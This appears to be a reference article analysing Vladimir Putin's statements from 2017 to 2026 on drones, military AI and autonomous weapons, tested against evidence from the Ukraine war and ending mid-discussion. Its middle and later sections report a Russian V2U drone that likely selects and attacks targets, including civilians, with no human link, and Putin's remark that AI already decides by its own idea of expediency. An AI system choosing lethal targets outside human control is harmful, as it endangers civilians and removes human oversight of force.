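# Vladimir Putin on military AI, drones and autonomous weapons

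## The 2017 prediction that drone battles would decide wars

On 1 September 2017, Russian president Vladimir Putin told students in Yaroslavl that drones would fight the wars of the future, and that a country would have to surrender once the enemy's drones had destroyed its own. Drones are uncrewed vehicles that operate in the air, on land or at sea. Putin has talked about drones, robots and artificial intelligence (AI) in war many times since. From 2022 he did so as commander of a country fighting a drone war in Ukraine, and in 2026 he also gave warnings about human survival. The war in Ukraine allows at least a partial test of his 2017 prediction.

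Putin made the forecast during a televised science lesson on the first day of the Russian school year. The organisers expected more than a million schoolchildren to watch online, according to the Kremlin's *National open lesson Russia Focused on the Future* (2017), an English transcript of his opening remarks. The children saw videos about nuclear icebreakers and a new space launch centre, and Putin urged them to choose a profession early. *Putin lectures Russian schoolchildren* (Sherwin, 2017) describes a half-hour lecture followed by questions. It quotes Alexander Baunov of the Carnegie Institute in Moscow, who had no doubt that the lesson was part of the campaign for the March 2018 presidential election. Because Putin made the remark about war during a careers talk, it is weak evidence of what Russia's generals were planning.

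The lesson is better known for another remark, that whoever leads in AI will be "the ruler of the world". Putin also warned against letting anyone monopolise the technology, and promised that if Russia came to lead, it would share its know-how with other countries, as it does with nuclear technology.

### What he said about drones, and who reported it

In the Associated Press' translation, Putin predicted that drones would fight future wars and said that "when one party's drones are destroyed by drones of another", that party "will have no other choice but to surrender" (*Vladimir Putin says the leader in artificial intelligence 'will be the ruler'*, 2017).

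The record of Putin's drone remark is thin, and English readers seem to depend on one translator for it. The Kremlin's English transcript stops at the end of his opening remarks and contains neither the drone passage nor the AI passage, so he presumably made both remarks later in the lesson. *Whoever leads in AI will rule the world* (2017), from the Russian state broadcaster RT, covers AI, space, medicine and the human brain, but not drones in war. Meyer (2017), in *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World*, took the AI quotations from RT and the drone forecast from the Associated Press. Wang's *Putin*, from the Chinese broadcaster CGTN, also credits the agency. The AI remark has several translations, which differ only in small ways. For example, the warning about monopoly refers to a "monopolist position" in one and a single "pair of hands" in another,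 from the local news site GantNews.

Later retellings added to the Associated Press report. Fox Business' *Russia's Putin* says Putin promised the AI leader first place in "military might", a phrase missing from the agency's text. The War Zone's *Putin Says Whoever Has the Best Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World* says he predicted wars that would be "almost entirely the realm of unmanned aircraft, vehicles, and ships". Some retellings changed the agency's "drones" to "autonomous drones". This addition matters most because it turns a forecast about uncrewed machines into one about machines that operate without human control. The agency's report does not connect the drone remark with the AI remark, and The War Zone pointed out that Putin had not been talking specifically about military uses of AI. Even so, as the Foreign Policy Research Institute (2022) observed, analysts often quote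 the "ruler of the world" line when they explain why Russia develops AI weapons.

### Three degrees of autonomy

Most drones have a human pilot, who steers from a distance while watching video from the drone. The typical example is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small, cheap machine that often carries an explosive charge. Even large operations can use a pilot for each drone. When Ukraine attacked Russian airfields on 1 June 2025, it used 117 drones, each with a skilled operator at the controls, according to Euromaidan Press' *Drones rack up 70% of troop losses in the Ukraine war*. The weak point is the link between pilot and drone. The enemy can jam a radio signal, and hills and buildings can block it as the drone descends. Some pilots therefore fly drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which jammers cannot disrupt.

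Software offers another way around jamming. The pilot flies the drone most of the way, picks out a vehicle on the screen and locks on to it. A program then keeps the vehicle in the centre of the picture and steers towards it, even if the link breaks. The pilot has still chosen the target, but cannot call off the strike once the link is lost. Such a drone is an AI-enabled weapon, meaning one in which software performs some tasks, such as navigation or target recognition, whether or not a human still makes the decision to strike.

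Once someone activates a lethal autonomous weapons system, it selects and attacks targets without further human action. The commander decides where and when to release it and what kinds of object it should look for, but not which particular truck or person it hits. States have not agreed on a legal definition of such weapons, and it is often impossible to tell from the outside what a given drone can do, since the difference may lie entirely in its software. Classifying a weapon as autonomous also does not settle how much human control is enough. A 2012 Pentagon directive, quoted by The War Zone, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force for both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. States discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties that already restricts landmines, incendiary weapons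 and blinding lasers. Formal expert talks on autonomous weapons under the treaty opened in late 2017.

Putin's forecast, as the Associated Press worded it, could come true with piloted drones alone, so it should be judged by how drones of every kind perform.

### Have drones become central to war?

In 2017, Putin predicted that drones would become central to war, and events have largely supported this. He also made a far more ambitious prediction, that losing the drone battle would force a country to surrender.

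Oleksandr Syrskyi, then commander-in-chief of Ukraine's armed forces, estimated that drones cause up to 70% of the losses of weapons and military equipment in the war, according to the Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's *Russia is adapting its armed forces for unmanned warfare* (2026). His figure is an upper bound, comes from one of the two armies, and excludes human casualties. Latvia's Constitution Protection Bureau, an intelligence service outside the war, similarly concluded in January 2026 that drones cause 70 to 80% of deaths and injuries on both sides, as AzVision's *Drones caused 3 out of every 4 Ukraine war casualties* (2026) reported. Latvia backs Ukraine and so isn't neutral, but its estimate covers both armies and doesn't rely on one general's claim.

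Drones caused under 10% of casualties early in the war and 80% four years later, according to Euromaidan Press' *Tanks hide, evacuations take days, and drones cause 80% of casualties* (2026), which summarises reporting by Reuters. Artillery caused about 80% in the early period. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, gives a higher share for drones in March 2026. By his count they killed or severely wounded roughly 34,000 Russian soldiers that month, or 96% of the total, against 1,363 for artillery and everything else. His figures, reported in Euromaidan Press' *Russian recruit reaches the front. Thirty minutes later, the drones find him*, cover only Russian losses and come from a government with every reason to promote its drones.

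As a rough check, Ukraine's own monthly counts are consistent with a drone share of 70 or 80%, but they can't confirm it. Militarnyi's *Russian Army Lost a Record 68,000 Troops in November* (2026) gives the Ukrainian General Staff's total of 68,104 Russians killed and wounded in November 2026, the highest of any month so far. Militarnyi's *20,000 in November and More Than 50,000 in Autumn 2026* (2026) reports that the Unmanned Systems Forces, Ukraine's separate drone branch, claimed to have struck more than 20,000 of them. That is about 30% of the total from a single branch, and ordinary brigades fly drones too.

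Drones have also made a strip 15 to 20 kilometres deep so dangerous that an armoured assault across it is close to suicidal, according to a Euromaidan Press article on Russia's tank losses. Russia lost 1,813 main battle tanks in 2025 alone. A Ukrainian tank commander told Reuters, in *Drones dominate Ukraine battlefield four years into fighting* (2026), that the tank duels seen early in the war are now almost impossible. In autumn 2025, Russia made drones a separate branch of its forces.

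Taken literally, though, Putin's prediction was not only that drones would be important. He described drones fighting drones, with people presumably behind them. In Ukraine, drones mostly target people, and infantry still has to take and hold the ground. *Ukraine's military losses fell by 25% over past 4 months* (Fenbert, 2026) quotes Ukraine's present commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, as saying that the army was conducting "assault and offensive operations" on two fronts in December 2026. Weapons other than drones often shoot drones down. By Drapatyi's figures, piloted F-16 fighters shoot down 40% of Russia's jet-powered attack drones.

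Some analysts think enthusiasm for drones has gone too far. Justin Bronk of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank, told Forces News that drones "are not a replacement for your high-end weapon systems" and that armies increasingly need them to get those other weapons to the target. A RUSI report described in Unmanned Airspace's *RUSI* finds that over-reliance on drones is causing Ukraine's forces significant problems, partly because Russia has the strongest counter-drone defences in the world. This argument is about what NATO should buy and does not contradict the casualty figures, but it does count against the idea that drones alone will fight future wars.

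### Does losing the drone battle force a surrender?

Neither side has lost all its drones, although both have come close with particular types. Ukraine now shoots down between 95 and 100% of Russia's ordinary propeller-driven Shahed attack drones, depending on the weather, Drapatyi said on 6 December 2026. In practice, a loss rate that high should count as "destroyed". Russia responded by building faster drones. Since late summer 2026 it has launched thousands of jet-powered Geran-4 and Geran-5 drones. In September Ukraine stopped only about 55% of 2,730, and some 1,200 got through. By December Ukraine was shooting down 80%, which Drapatyi still called "a bloody awful situation". Fenbert (2026) reports these rates in *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*, along with a UN count in which civilian deaths in October were 95% higher than a year before.

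Ukraine's long-range strike drones have a similarly low success rate, with only around 10% reaching their targets, according to RUSI research reported in Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses*. Ukraine keeps sending them because Russia can protect its most important sites but, according to Euromaidan Press's (2025) summary of another RUSI report, cannot defend everywhere. Russia is also firing surface-to-air missiles faster than it can make them.

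Putin's prediction applies only once one side's drones have been destroyed, which has not happened in nearly five years of war. The war has therefore not strictly refuted it, but has cast doubt on whether such a defeat is possible between two industrial countries. An attack drone is ammunition, which its owner expects to lose on its first flight and has already ordered a replacement for, whereas the prediction treats drones like a battle fleet, which an enemy can sink and which takes years to rebuild. To take away a country's drones, an enemy would have to shut down the factories, the training of pilots and the supply of parts. About 80% of the electronics in Russian drones come from China, according to an estimate in Euromaidan Press, so their production is out of Ukraine's reach.

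The forecast is easier to defend if we read it more loosely, as a claim about which side has the upper hand in drones on a given stretch of front. In the summer of 2025 Russian drones, many of them on fibre-optic cables, closed the supply roads behind Pokrovsk in eastern Ukraine. The Institute for the Study of War, a US research group, credited these strikes with enabling rapid Russian advances after months of slow fighting. Fog provides something like a natural experiment because it blinds drone pilots for a day. Russia attacked under fog towards Kramatorsk and Sloviansk on 13 November 2026, and the number of soldiers that Ukraine's drone branch reported hitting fell to 437 from 688 the day before, according to Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine's drone forces beat their daily record for Russian troops hit*. If the Russian army waits for fog before attacking, it evidently believes that drones decide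 local battles. However, a single day is limited evidence, and the reported number of soldiers hit was still high despite the fog.

The ground war of 2026 supports the forecast less than it might seem to. Kyiv Independent reported in mid-2026 that Russian advances had largely stalled and that small drones were causing about 80% of casualties. By Drapatyi's figures, in UNITED24 Media's *Russia Will Lose the War, Ukraine's Top General Says*, Russia took about 1,700 square kilometres in 2026, half of what it took in 2025, while Ukraine won back more than 1,200. Drapatyi also claims 15 Russian casualties for every Ukrainian one. But the same account gives much of the credit to army reforms, such as a review of the officer corps and changes to the assault regiments, so the whole change can't be attributed to drones. And if the casualty ratio is anywhere near right, it is evidence against Putin's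 forecast, because Russia has kept attacking despite those losses.

A country that lost all its drones would still have choices other than surrender. Russia would still have its artillery, ballistic missiles and nuclear weapons. Ukraine kept fighting early in the war, when drones caused fewer than one casualty in ten. The Latvian service's reading of the war is nearly the opposite of Putin's. It holds that when both sides have drones in such numbers, fighting at the front becomes more dynamic and a strategic breakthrough by either side becomes less likely.

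## Putin's wartime statements on drones and AI in Russian weapons

After the Yaroslavl lesson, Putin spoke about drones and AI in war mostly to generals, ministers and arms makers, and mostly about what Russia should buy. Once the war in Ukraine began, his main concern was getting enough drones to the front. He came close to endorsing autonomous weapons only once, in December 2025. He never says in the transcripts and news agency reports of these speeches that a human must decide whether to strike. Russia has probably already used a drone in Ukraine that chooses its own targets.

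### From AI in general to a shortage of drones, 2019–2025

On 22 November 2019, Putin told Russia's Security Council that weapons development should involve "active use of artificial intelligence technologies", the state news agency TASS reported. He also asked for more types of reconnaissance and attack drones, and for robots that could do various jobs on the battlefield. On 21 December 2020, he told the Defence Ministry's yearly board meeting that weapons with elements of AI would "largely determine the battle outcome in the near future" and that the army should use them more in training, according to TASS's *AI use in controlling weaponry in future will largely determine battle outcome*. He had made a similar forecast in 2017, but with drones as the deciding factor.

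On 2 November 2021, Putin told his defence chiefs that the military had more than 2,000 drones. He asked for more work on them, especially with AI, according to an AFP report in Malay Mail (2021). He said that drones had proved effective in recent conflicts. A year earlier, Turkish and Israeli drones had helped Azerbaijan beat Armenia in Nagorno-Karabakh. Russia invaded Ukraine less than four months after Putin's remarks, and in 2024 he admitted that some of the drones it had at the time of the invasion were too expensive and too complicated to operate.

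At the first wartime board meeting, on 21 December 2022, Putin said he wanted drones throughout the army, down to sections and platoons. He also wanted a single reconnaissance network that would pass on targets for strikes in real time, with secure links to headquarters and commanders. He added that each soldier should soon receive information from a drone, and that industry could build aerial and ground drones with "artificial intelligence elements". TASS's *Putin highlights need to integrate combat drones into single network* has the fullest English account. A year later, on 19 December 2023, he told the board that the war had revealed "problems", and called for better communications, reconnaissance and targeting. Pohorilov (2023), citing Russian agencies, reported in *Putin wants to use AI in war and send lasers and robots* that he also asked for many more drones and for equipment that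 uses AI.

Putin was more specific about AI for the troops on 16 December 2024, when he told the Defence Ministry's board about robotic systems, some of them using AI. He listed reconnaissance and attack drones, uncrewed boats and multipurpose robotic platforms. Translations differ on whether the troops were already receiving them. In TASS's *Russian Armed Forces to receive advanced systems, including those using AI*, the systems "will be delivered". In DGKSP's *Russlands militärpolitisches Fazit 2024 zur Erweiterten Kollegiumssitzung des Verteidigungsministeriums* (2025), a German translation of the Kremlin transcript, the troops are receiving them. Putin also called for higher production and for drone operator training that draws on real combat. Defence Minister Andrei Belousov told the same meeting that the army was receiving 23 times as many drones as in 2022.

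On 23 April 2025, Putin told the Military-Industrial Commission, which oversees arms production, that the troops had received over 1.5 million drones in 2024 and that drones were "still in short supply". He put deliveries of FPV drones at about 4,000 a day. At that rate, FPV drones would make up nearly all of the 1.5 million, so most of the drones Russia was buying probably needed a pilot. Half a day's deliveries would equal the entire 2021 stock, although the 2021 count presumably left out such small drones.

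In the same speech he asked for more domestic AI in automated battle command systems, where it would help commanders run a battle. According to the Kremlin's *Meeting of the Military-Industrial Commission* (2025), he said that those who first use AI in the military sphere "will have huge advantages on the battlefield".

### A drone branch and a ten-year programme

Putin announced on 12 June 2025 that Russia was creating "unmanned systems troops" as a separate branch of its forces, and demanded that they deploy quickly. He was speaking at a meeting on the next state armaments programme, Russia's ten-year plan for developing and buying weapons. He said he knew how Ukraine handled drones, but "on the whole, I do not believe we are lagging behind on anything" (Arab News, *Russia's Putin calls for quick development of drone forces*, 2025). *Putin announces creation of unmanned systems forces in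 Russia* (Kizilov, 2025) has a narrower wording, that Russia isn't lagging "in any way here", which may refer only to drone forces.

He also ordered that the new programme bring AI into weapons on a large scale and include ground and naval robots, according to Bondar (2026). Her study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, is the most detailed public account of what Russia has done in response to such orders.

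At the Defence Ministry's board meeting on 17 December 2025, Putin called for wider use of AI in command systems and in "autonomous combat systems". The phrase comes from DGKSP's *Russlands militärpolitisches Fazit 2025 zur Erweiterten Sitzung des Kollegiums des Verteidigungsministeriums* (2026), a German translation of the official transcript. He did not define it, and it could cover drones that only navigate by themselves as well as weapons that choose their own targets. Belousov was a little more precise, saying in TASS's *Introduction of AI technologies in military requires special attention* (2025) that Russia had begun that year to deliver drones with automatic target acquisition and autonomous navigation. Even "automatic target acquisition" may mean only that software locks on to something a pilot has already picked.

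On 19 December, Putin said in his televised phone-in that Russia was already among the world leaders in drones. He promised the army more of them and announced support for inventors. According to the Russian news site www1.ru, he also admitted that the army was short of heavy drones like the large Ukrainian bombers that Russian soldiers call "Baba Yaga". Private citizens and businesses had raised 83 billion roubles for military drones.

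The armaments programme for 2027 to 2036 was ready for Putin's approval by the end of that month. On 26 December 2025, before a meeting he was to hold on the programme, the Kremlin announced that it would make wide use of AI. TASS's *Russia plans to widely use AI technologies in weapons systems* (2025) lists nuclear forces, space, air defence, communications, electronic warfare, and uncrewed and robotic systems among its priorities. Putin also put AI for national security and defence on the Security Council's agenda, according to Business Magazine's *Putin Discussed AI Development Measures with Security Council* (2025). The programme is the firmest commitment in the series because it governs what Russia buys for a decade. However, it is classified, so outsiders can't tell how much money will go to AI or whether any of it will pay for weapons that select targets.

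Putin's 2026 statements added little detail, though he gave AI a higher place in government. Bondar reports that on 26 February he created a presidential commission on AI whose members include the defence minister and the head of the FSB, the domestic security service. On 4 June he met the heads of international news agencies in St Petersburg, a day after Ukrainian drones set fire to an oil terminal in the city and hit a nearby naval base. Michigan Public's *Putin says Russia will bolster air defenses* quotes him as saying, "To our regret, some of them break through". He promised to strengthen Russia's air defences, which a year earlier he had credited with destroying more than 80,000 targets during the war.

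On 12 June 2026, Putin told soldiers at the Kremlin that "very active work" was under way on FPV drones and drones with AI, according to RT's *Путин* (2026). On 18 September he told the Military-Industrial Commission that work on AI would continue as Russia carried out its arms programmes, according to *Путин* (2026), a report by the state agency RIA Novosti. On 5 December he told young scientists and winners of a skills championship in St Petersburg that the armed forces were opening new lines of work, primarily with AI. He said these involved both the command of troops and the search for new means of fighting, according to RIA Novosti's *Путин отметил использование ИИ в ВС России в процессах управления войсками* (2026). The quoted remarks do not repeat the warnings about AI that he had given that autumn.

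### Who decides to strike?

Putin seldom made clear how much of the work he expected software to do. Several speeches fall under more than one heading.

| What he described | When |
|---|---|
| Drones that humans steer or direct | 21 December 2022; 16 December 2024; 23 April 2025 |
| AI that helps commanders | 23 April 2025; 17 December 2025; 5 December 2026 |
| AI in weapons or drones, with no word on who picks the target | 22 November 2019; 21 December 2020; 2 November 2021; 21 December 2022; 19 December 2023; 16 December 2024; 12 June 2025; 26 December 2025 (Kremlin announcement); 12 June, 18 September and 5 December 2026 |
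| "Autonomous combat systems", undefined | 17 December 2025 |
| Drones or air defence, without AI | 19 December 2025; 4 June 2026 |

Putin never told any of these audiences whether a machine should choose whom to kill. Some of his requests implied that people would be involved. In 2022 he asked for secure links between drones and commanders, and in 2024 he asked for better-trained operators. But these were practical requirements of the drones Russia then had, and he did not present them as limits on later drones.

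His silence is only weak evidence of what he thinks, since speeches about procurement are not an obvious place for rules on the use of force. But nothing in these speeches would stop the Defence Ministry from buying a fully autonomous weapon. Russia's draft AI law of March 2026 would not stop it either because, as Bondar notes, the draft exempts defence and security.

### What Russia has fielded

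Bondar worked only from open sources. She compared Russian policy documents and official statements with more than 150 Russian Telegram channels, many of them run by engineers and volunteers who build drones for the front, and with interviews with Ukrainian soldiers. For details of the components inside Russian drones, she relied largely on Ukrainian specialists and on Ukrainian military intelligence's database of captured parts. Ukraine has an interest in making Russian weapons look alarming and full of Western electronics, but its specialists could examine the wreckage directly.

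Bondar's most serious conclusion is that Russia has "likely" used a fully autonomous weapon, the V2U attack drone, in combat and has kept developing it despite civilian casualties. The V2U carries a warhead of up to 3 kilograms over roughly 40 to 60 kilometres. Those that Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 had mobile-network modems that an operator could use to reach them. Those from October and November had no modem or other outside link. They fly low without satellite navigation, using a laser altimeter and other sensors. The drone carries an Nvidia computer and reportedly runs an image-recognition network that can pick out vehicles, infrastructure and people.

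The missing modem is good evidence that nobody could steer these drones or call them off. It doesn't prove that they choose targets, because a drone without a link can also fly to a preset point, but the computer and the recognition software make target selection the likelier explanation. In Bondar's most dramatic example, from May 2025, seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route after detecting a group of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked together. But V2Us still had modems in June and July of that year, so an operator may have redirected them. Bondar also suggests that the drones recognise one another by wing markings and use this to coordinate, but says she can't confirm it.

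Lock-on software, which takes over only after a human has chosen the target, is far more common. The Molniya is a cheap foam and plywood plane that volunteers first built in garages and the state then paid to mass-produce. Its software follows the target by contrast and movement, and cannot tell a tank from a lorry. The first version cost about $300, against about $50,000 for the Lancet, an older attack drone. In September 2025, Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2 drones and about 400 Lancets. Every mass-produced Molniya has basic AI, and the type has been at the front since May 2024, so Putin would have been right to tell the board in December 2024 that troops were already receiving drones with AI. Still, 2,200 a month is far fewer than the roughly 120,000 FPV drones a month implied by a rate of 4,000 a day.

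The Lancet's autonomy is less certain. One operator described switching on a function called "Ira" that guides the drone through its final approach. But Ukrainian specialists who studied footage of a Lancet hitting a sea drone told CSIS that a human was probably steering until impact.

Centrally controlled drone swarms remain a plan. The manufacturer Kronshtadt has promoted them since 2021, including a system in which one large drone would direct up to ten small ones. Bondar found no sign that Russia has used this system, and the Ukrainian soldiers she consulted had not seen it. Russia readily tests unfinished weapons in combat, so she thinks the system's absence strongly suggests that it doesn't work yet. By August 2025, industry observers thought Kronshtadt was heading for bankruptcy.

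Russia's use of AI in troop command, which Putin brought up again in December 2026, has also developed differently from how he described it. In December 2024 he asked for one information system to connect reconnaissance and strike weapons at every level of command. CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare* finds that Russia no longer gives priority to a single, comprehensive system. The war has pushed it towards separate programs for particular tactical jobs. These can still be useful. Putin told the board in 2024 that more than 6,500 sets of mobile information-sharing equipment had cut the time it took to assign tasks to units by a third to a half.

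### Is Russia lagging?

Defence Minister Belousov's account contradicts Putin's June 2025 denial that Russia lagged in drones. At the December board meeting, with Putin present, Belousov said that Ukraine had held the advantage in tactical drones the year before and that the turning point came only in August 2025. Even on the narrower reading of Putin's denial, Russia was behind, since Ukraine had set up its drone branch in 2024 and Russia's did not exist until autumn 2025.

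By the end of 2025 the claim was more defensible, at least for small drones. Belousov said Russia now had twice as many tactical drones as Ukraine. He has a motive to say so, but Ukrainian units also reported abrupt shifts in Russian tactics and better coordination where Rubicon was fighting, according to Bondar. Rubicon is an elite drone unit and training centre that the Defence Ministry founded in August 2024, partly by absorbing volunteer formations. Its crews attack supply routes and the antennas and satellite terminals that Ukrainian drone units depend on, then teach other units to do the same.

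Russia is now building a much larger force on this model. The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service expects the reform to produce around 190 drone battalions, most of them aerial drone units in the ground forces, airborne troops and naval infantry. The navy is forming units of attack boats in all its fleets. Ground robots are less advanced and mostly carry supplies or deal with mines. The Estonian service expects the pace of the expansion to depend on how long the war lasts and how it ends. The 190 battalions will also need many trained people, but Bondar cites reports that some contract soldiers get only three weeks of training before they go to the front.

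The claim to be among the world leaders is much weaker outside small drones. Putin conceded the shortage of heavy drones in the same phone-in, and the gaps in air defence six months later. In early 2026, after viewing uncrewed civilian vehicles at a Moscow metro depot, he said Russia still lagged significantly behind some other countries, according to the Bulgarian news site Fakti.bg. He was talking about the civilian economy, but several of the army's drone programmes grew out of civilian technology.

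Russia also depends on other countries for the electronics that make AI possible. Bondar counted 705 processors, memory units and sensors for AI in captured Russian drones. Companies based in the United States had made more than half of them, including about 57% of the processors and 69% of the memory, while Chinese companies had made less than 9%. Her count differs from the estimate that 80% of the electronics in Russian drones come from China because it covers only parts relevant to AI and sorts them by manufacturer. She agrees that most such parts now reach Russia through China. In November 2025 Putin insisted that defence must rely exclusively on domestically developed AI. But Bondar finds that Russian developers build on foreign models that anyone can download, such as Meta's Llama and China's Qwen, and run their software on foreign chips.

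When Putin met the soldiers in June 2026, he also said that Russia's low-orbit satellites were as good as Starlink, the American network that Ukraine's forces use. Yet a Russian reconnaissance drone, the Molniya-2R, has reportedly used Starlink, and Russia plans to provide internet coverage by 2030 with just 292 satellites. Russia is trying to close the gap, and the head of its space agency told Putin in early 2026 that it would make 200,000 satellite terminals for drones that year. Production on that scale suggests that Russia expects many of its drones to stay linked to a human operator.

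## Putin's 2026 warnings about AI in war

In autumn 2026, Putin twice warned publicly about AI while ordering it for his army. On 1 October, at the Valdai Discussion Club, he called the limits of AI in security a question of humanity's survival. On 26 November, at a technology conference in Moscow, he said AI could become an even more powerful tool for creation or harm, including in war. He asked for an international discussion about AI in weapons and for rules about AI in general. In the published reports, he did not ask for a treaty or name a forum.

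### The Valdai speech

The Valdai Discussion Club brings together Russian and foreign specialists in politics, economics and history every year. The state news agency RIA Novosti helped to found it in 2004. Its 2026 theme was responsibility for the future and whether there are limits to what is possible. Putin's session lasted more than three hours, and the public saw his words mostly as excerpts in media that the Russian state owns or funds.

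The news site Life.ru has the fullest account of Putin's warning about weapons. He said that the limits of using AI in security were "a question of humanity's survival". He argued that AI makes the means of fighting more effective, but that conflicts are also becoming increasingly destructive. He therefore wanted an honest, professional international discussion about what modern methods of fighting are becoming and where they may lead. He also asked how to preserve humanitarian limits as destructive power grows, and said it was important to restrain the cruellest forms of armed conflict.

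More effective weapons do not necessarily make wars more destructive. An accurate weapon can do less damage to everything near its target, which is a common argument for using AI in weapons. Putin does not address this argument in his reported remarks. His point would be more convincing if it were about quantity or speed, because cheap, accurate weapons let an army strike far more often, and fast ones leave less time to correct a mistake.

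It is also unclear which humanitarian limits he had in mind. Asking how to "preserve" limits suggests that he meant existing rules, such as the requirement under international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict) that attackers distinguish civilians from combatants. But "preserve" comes from Life.ru's paraphrase, not a direct quotation, so this reading is uncertain.

### Machines that already decide

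The government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta quoted Putin as saying that a case "is already being recorded" in which AI "itself makes a decision, based on its own understanding of expediency". He said this "applies to both civilian and military use". He added that as AI spreads, its role will grow and algorithms will take on more responsibility.

Neither Rossiyskaya Gazeta nor the business news agency Prime identifies the case. Both print the passage in the same words, including a grammatical slip, so they probably relied on one transcription and count as a single source. The transcriber may have misheard Putin, who may have been describing a trend rather than a particular case. "A case is being recorded" is an odd phrase in Russian, and it sounds almost the same as the ordinary phrase "cases are being recorded". The plural would also fit the next sentence better, since one case could hardly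 be both civilian and military.

Putin's description would fit Russia's own V2U, the attack drone that Bondar thinks has probably chosen its own targets in Ukraine. But the published passage does not link his description to the V2U, and Putin did not say whose AI was making the decisions. "Makes a decision" could also mean much less than choosing a target, such as picking a route after the drone loses its radio link.

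Putin's one concrete example was Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on duty in September 1983 when the early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five intercontinental missiles. Petrov rightly doubted the data. According to the state broadcaster's news site Vesti, Putin said a standard machine or algorithm would have treated the data as direct grounds for a retaliatory strike. He credited people with intuition and the ability to find unusual solutions that sometimes prove to be the only correct ones.

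The story is a good argument for keeping people in nuclear warning and command, but a weaker one for keeping them in control of drones. Petrov had time to doubt the alarm, and he was in contact with both the system and his superiors. A drone pilot whose signal has been jammed can't act on any doubts. Someone could consistently want a human in every decision to launch nuclear missiles and also want drones that finish an attack alone.

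### "Impossible to stop"

Along with the warning, Putin said that human history shows technical progress cannot be stopped, but that people must understand its consequences, above all in military use. Two years earlier at Valdai, he had similarly said that AI was "impossible to ban" and that Russia had to develop its own "sovereign" AI. The Russian government then rewrote a patriotic school lesson in the middle of term to include those remarks, according to Meduza's *Russian authorities rush out new patriotic lesson for high schoolers* (2024), which cites the news outlet Agentstvo.

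If progress can't be stopped, a ban on developing AI is pointless, but a ban on particular weapons may still work. The CCW's limits on blinding lasers, for example, have not stopped engineers from improving lasers for other purposes. Putin's premise therefore leaves room for a treaty on autonomous weapons, but it makes one harder to design, because an army could quickly add tank-recognition software to a drone, and that software is closely related to software with civilian uses.

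In the same speech, Putin asked how countries that increasingly depend on digital technology could protect their security and identity without cutting themselves off from the world's progress or falling behind. He also said some experts fear that AI could be used to make everyone alike, through algorithms set up to serve particular people's interests. He called the possible result "digital totalitarianism" and, according to Rossiyskaya Gazeta, compared it with the totalitarian societies of the past. Part of his worry about AI, then, is about who controls it, and a country can address that by building its own models, without an agreement on weapons.

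### Discussion, rules or a treaty?

Later in the session, in a different setting, Putin said it "would be very good" to work out, in good time, rules for using AI "in the interests of all humanity". According to Rossiyskaya Gazeta, he was answering a question about whether he uses AI himself. RT reported the remark almost two hours after Life.ru reported the one about survival.

Most of that answer was about AI in general rather than war. Putin compared the roughly 5 trillion connections that experts attribute to AI with about 1,000 trillion in the human cerebral cortex. He said the brain runs on 20 watts, while AI needs infrastructure on the scale of a nuclear or hydroelectric power station. He granted that AI has more active knowledge and produces results faster. He wanted rules early because the technology is developing so quickly that its consequences are very hard to forecast.

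Life.ru's headline on this was that Putin had proposed introducing rules for AI throughout the world, but in the quoted words he only expressed a wish. He did not say who should write the rules, what they should forbid or whether they should be binding. A treaty would satisfy that wish, but so would a voluntary code or a declaration.

In the same answer, Putin made his clearest statement of principle. Prime quotes him as saying that AI, "at any rate as of today", can and should be used as a tool in human hands, and that final decisions "must certainly" rest with the human. Applied to weapons, this principle would forbid fully autonomous ones. He said nothing like it in the wartime procurement speeches.

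However, Putin did not apply it to weapons, and he qualified it with "as of today", which could mean that people should keep the final decision only until AI becomes more reliable. Grammatically, the phrase belongs to the first half of the sentence, about AI as a tool, and the second half sounds unconditional. Even if it is unconditional, "final decision" is a loose standard, because an army could say that the commander who releases an autonomous drone has already made that decision.

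Putin's reported remarks on the United Nations that evening were about reforming it. RIA Novosti summarised him as saying that much criticism of the organisation was justified and that Russia wanted a fair reform that took account of Africa, Asia and Latin America. The reports do not connect these remarks with AI or mention the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, where Russia refused a negotiating mandate the following month. The reports are excerpts, so he may have said more about AI than they include. But if he had proposed a treaty on AI weapons, Russian state media would presumably have reported it prominently.

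### "Tool" or "weapon" at AI Journey

Putin returned to the subject on 26 November at AI Journey, a yearly conference that the Russian bank Sber has held since 2019. Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, the president of Kazakhstan, also took part. Putin introduced AI safety as something "everyone is talking about". He said that growing autonomy and the arrival of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, could make AI an even more powerful tool in human hands. People could use it, he said, to create, "as always happens", or to do harm, including in military and security matters.

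RIA Novosti reported in its headline that AI could become a still more powerful weapon (*oruzhie*). But the agency quoted Putin as saying *orudie*, which usually means a tool or implement, though in military Russian it can also mean an artillery gun. RT used *orudie* in both its headline and its quotation.

"Tool" is almost certainly right, because it appears in both reports of his words and a weapon for creation would make little sense. Putin was making the familiar point that a technology can serve good or bad ends, and war was one of several examples. The headline's "weapon" changes his meaning considerably, making the remark read as a forecast about armaments, or even a boast, from a president whose arms programme makes wide use of AI. The word was an editor's and doesn't prove that Putin called AI a weapon.

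The correct word also implies a different source of danger from the one Putin described at Valdai in October, which was AI that makes decisions according to its own idea of what is expedient. In November he described AI as a tool in human hands, whose harm depended on how people used it. Yet he also gave growing autonomy as a reason the tool would become more powerful. The more a program decides for itself, the less it resembles a tool in someone's hands, and his quoted remarks don't resolve this tension.

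Putin did not ask for rules or talks in the passage on harm. In the same speech, he proposed updating Russia's national AI strategy to 2036, the year the new armaments programme also ends. He also said AI should spread more widely through the economy and people's lives.

### Concern about escalation or a costless posture?

Putin may really fear that AI will cause wars to escalate. He may also have called for discussion because doing so sounds responsible without committing Russia to anything.

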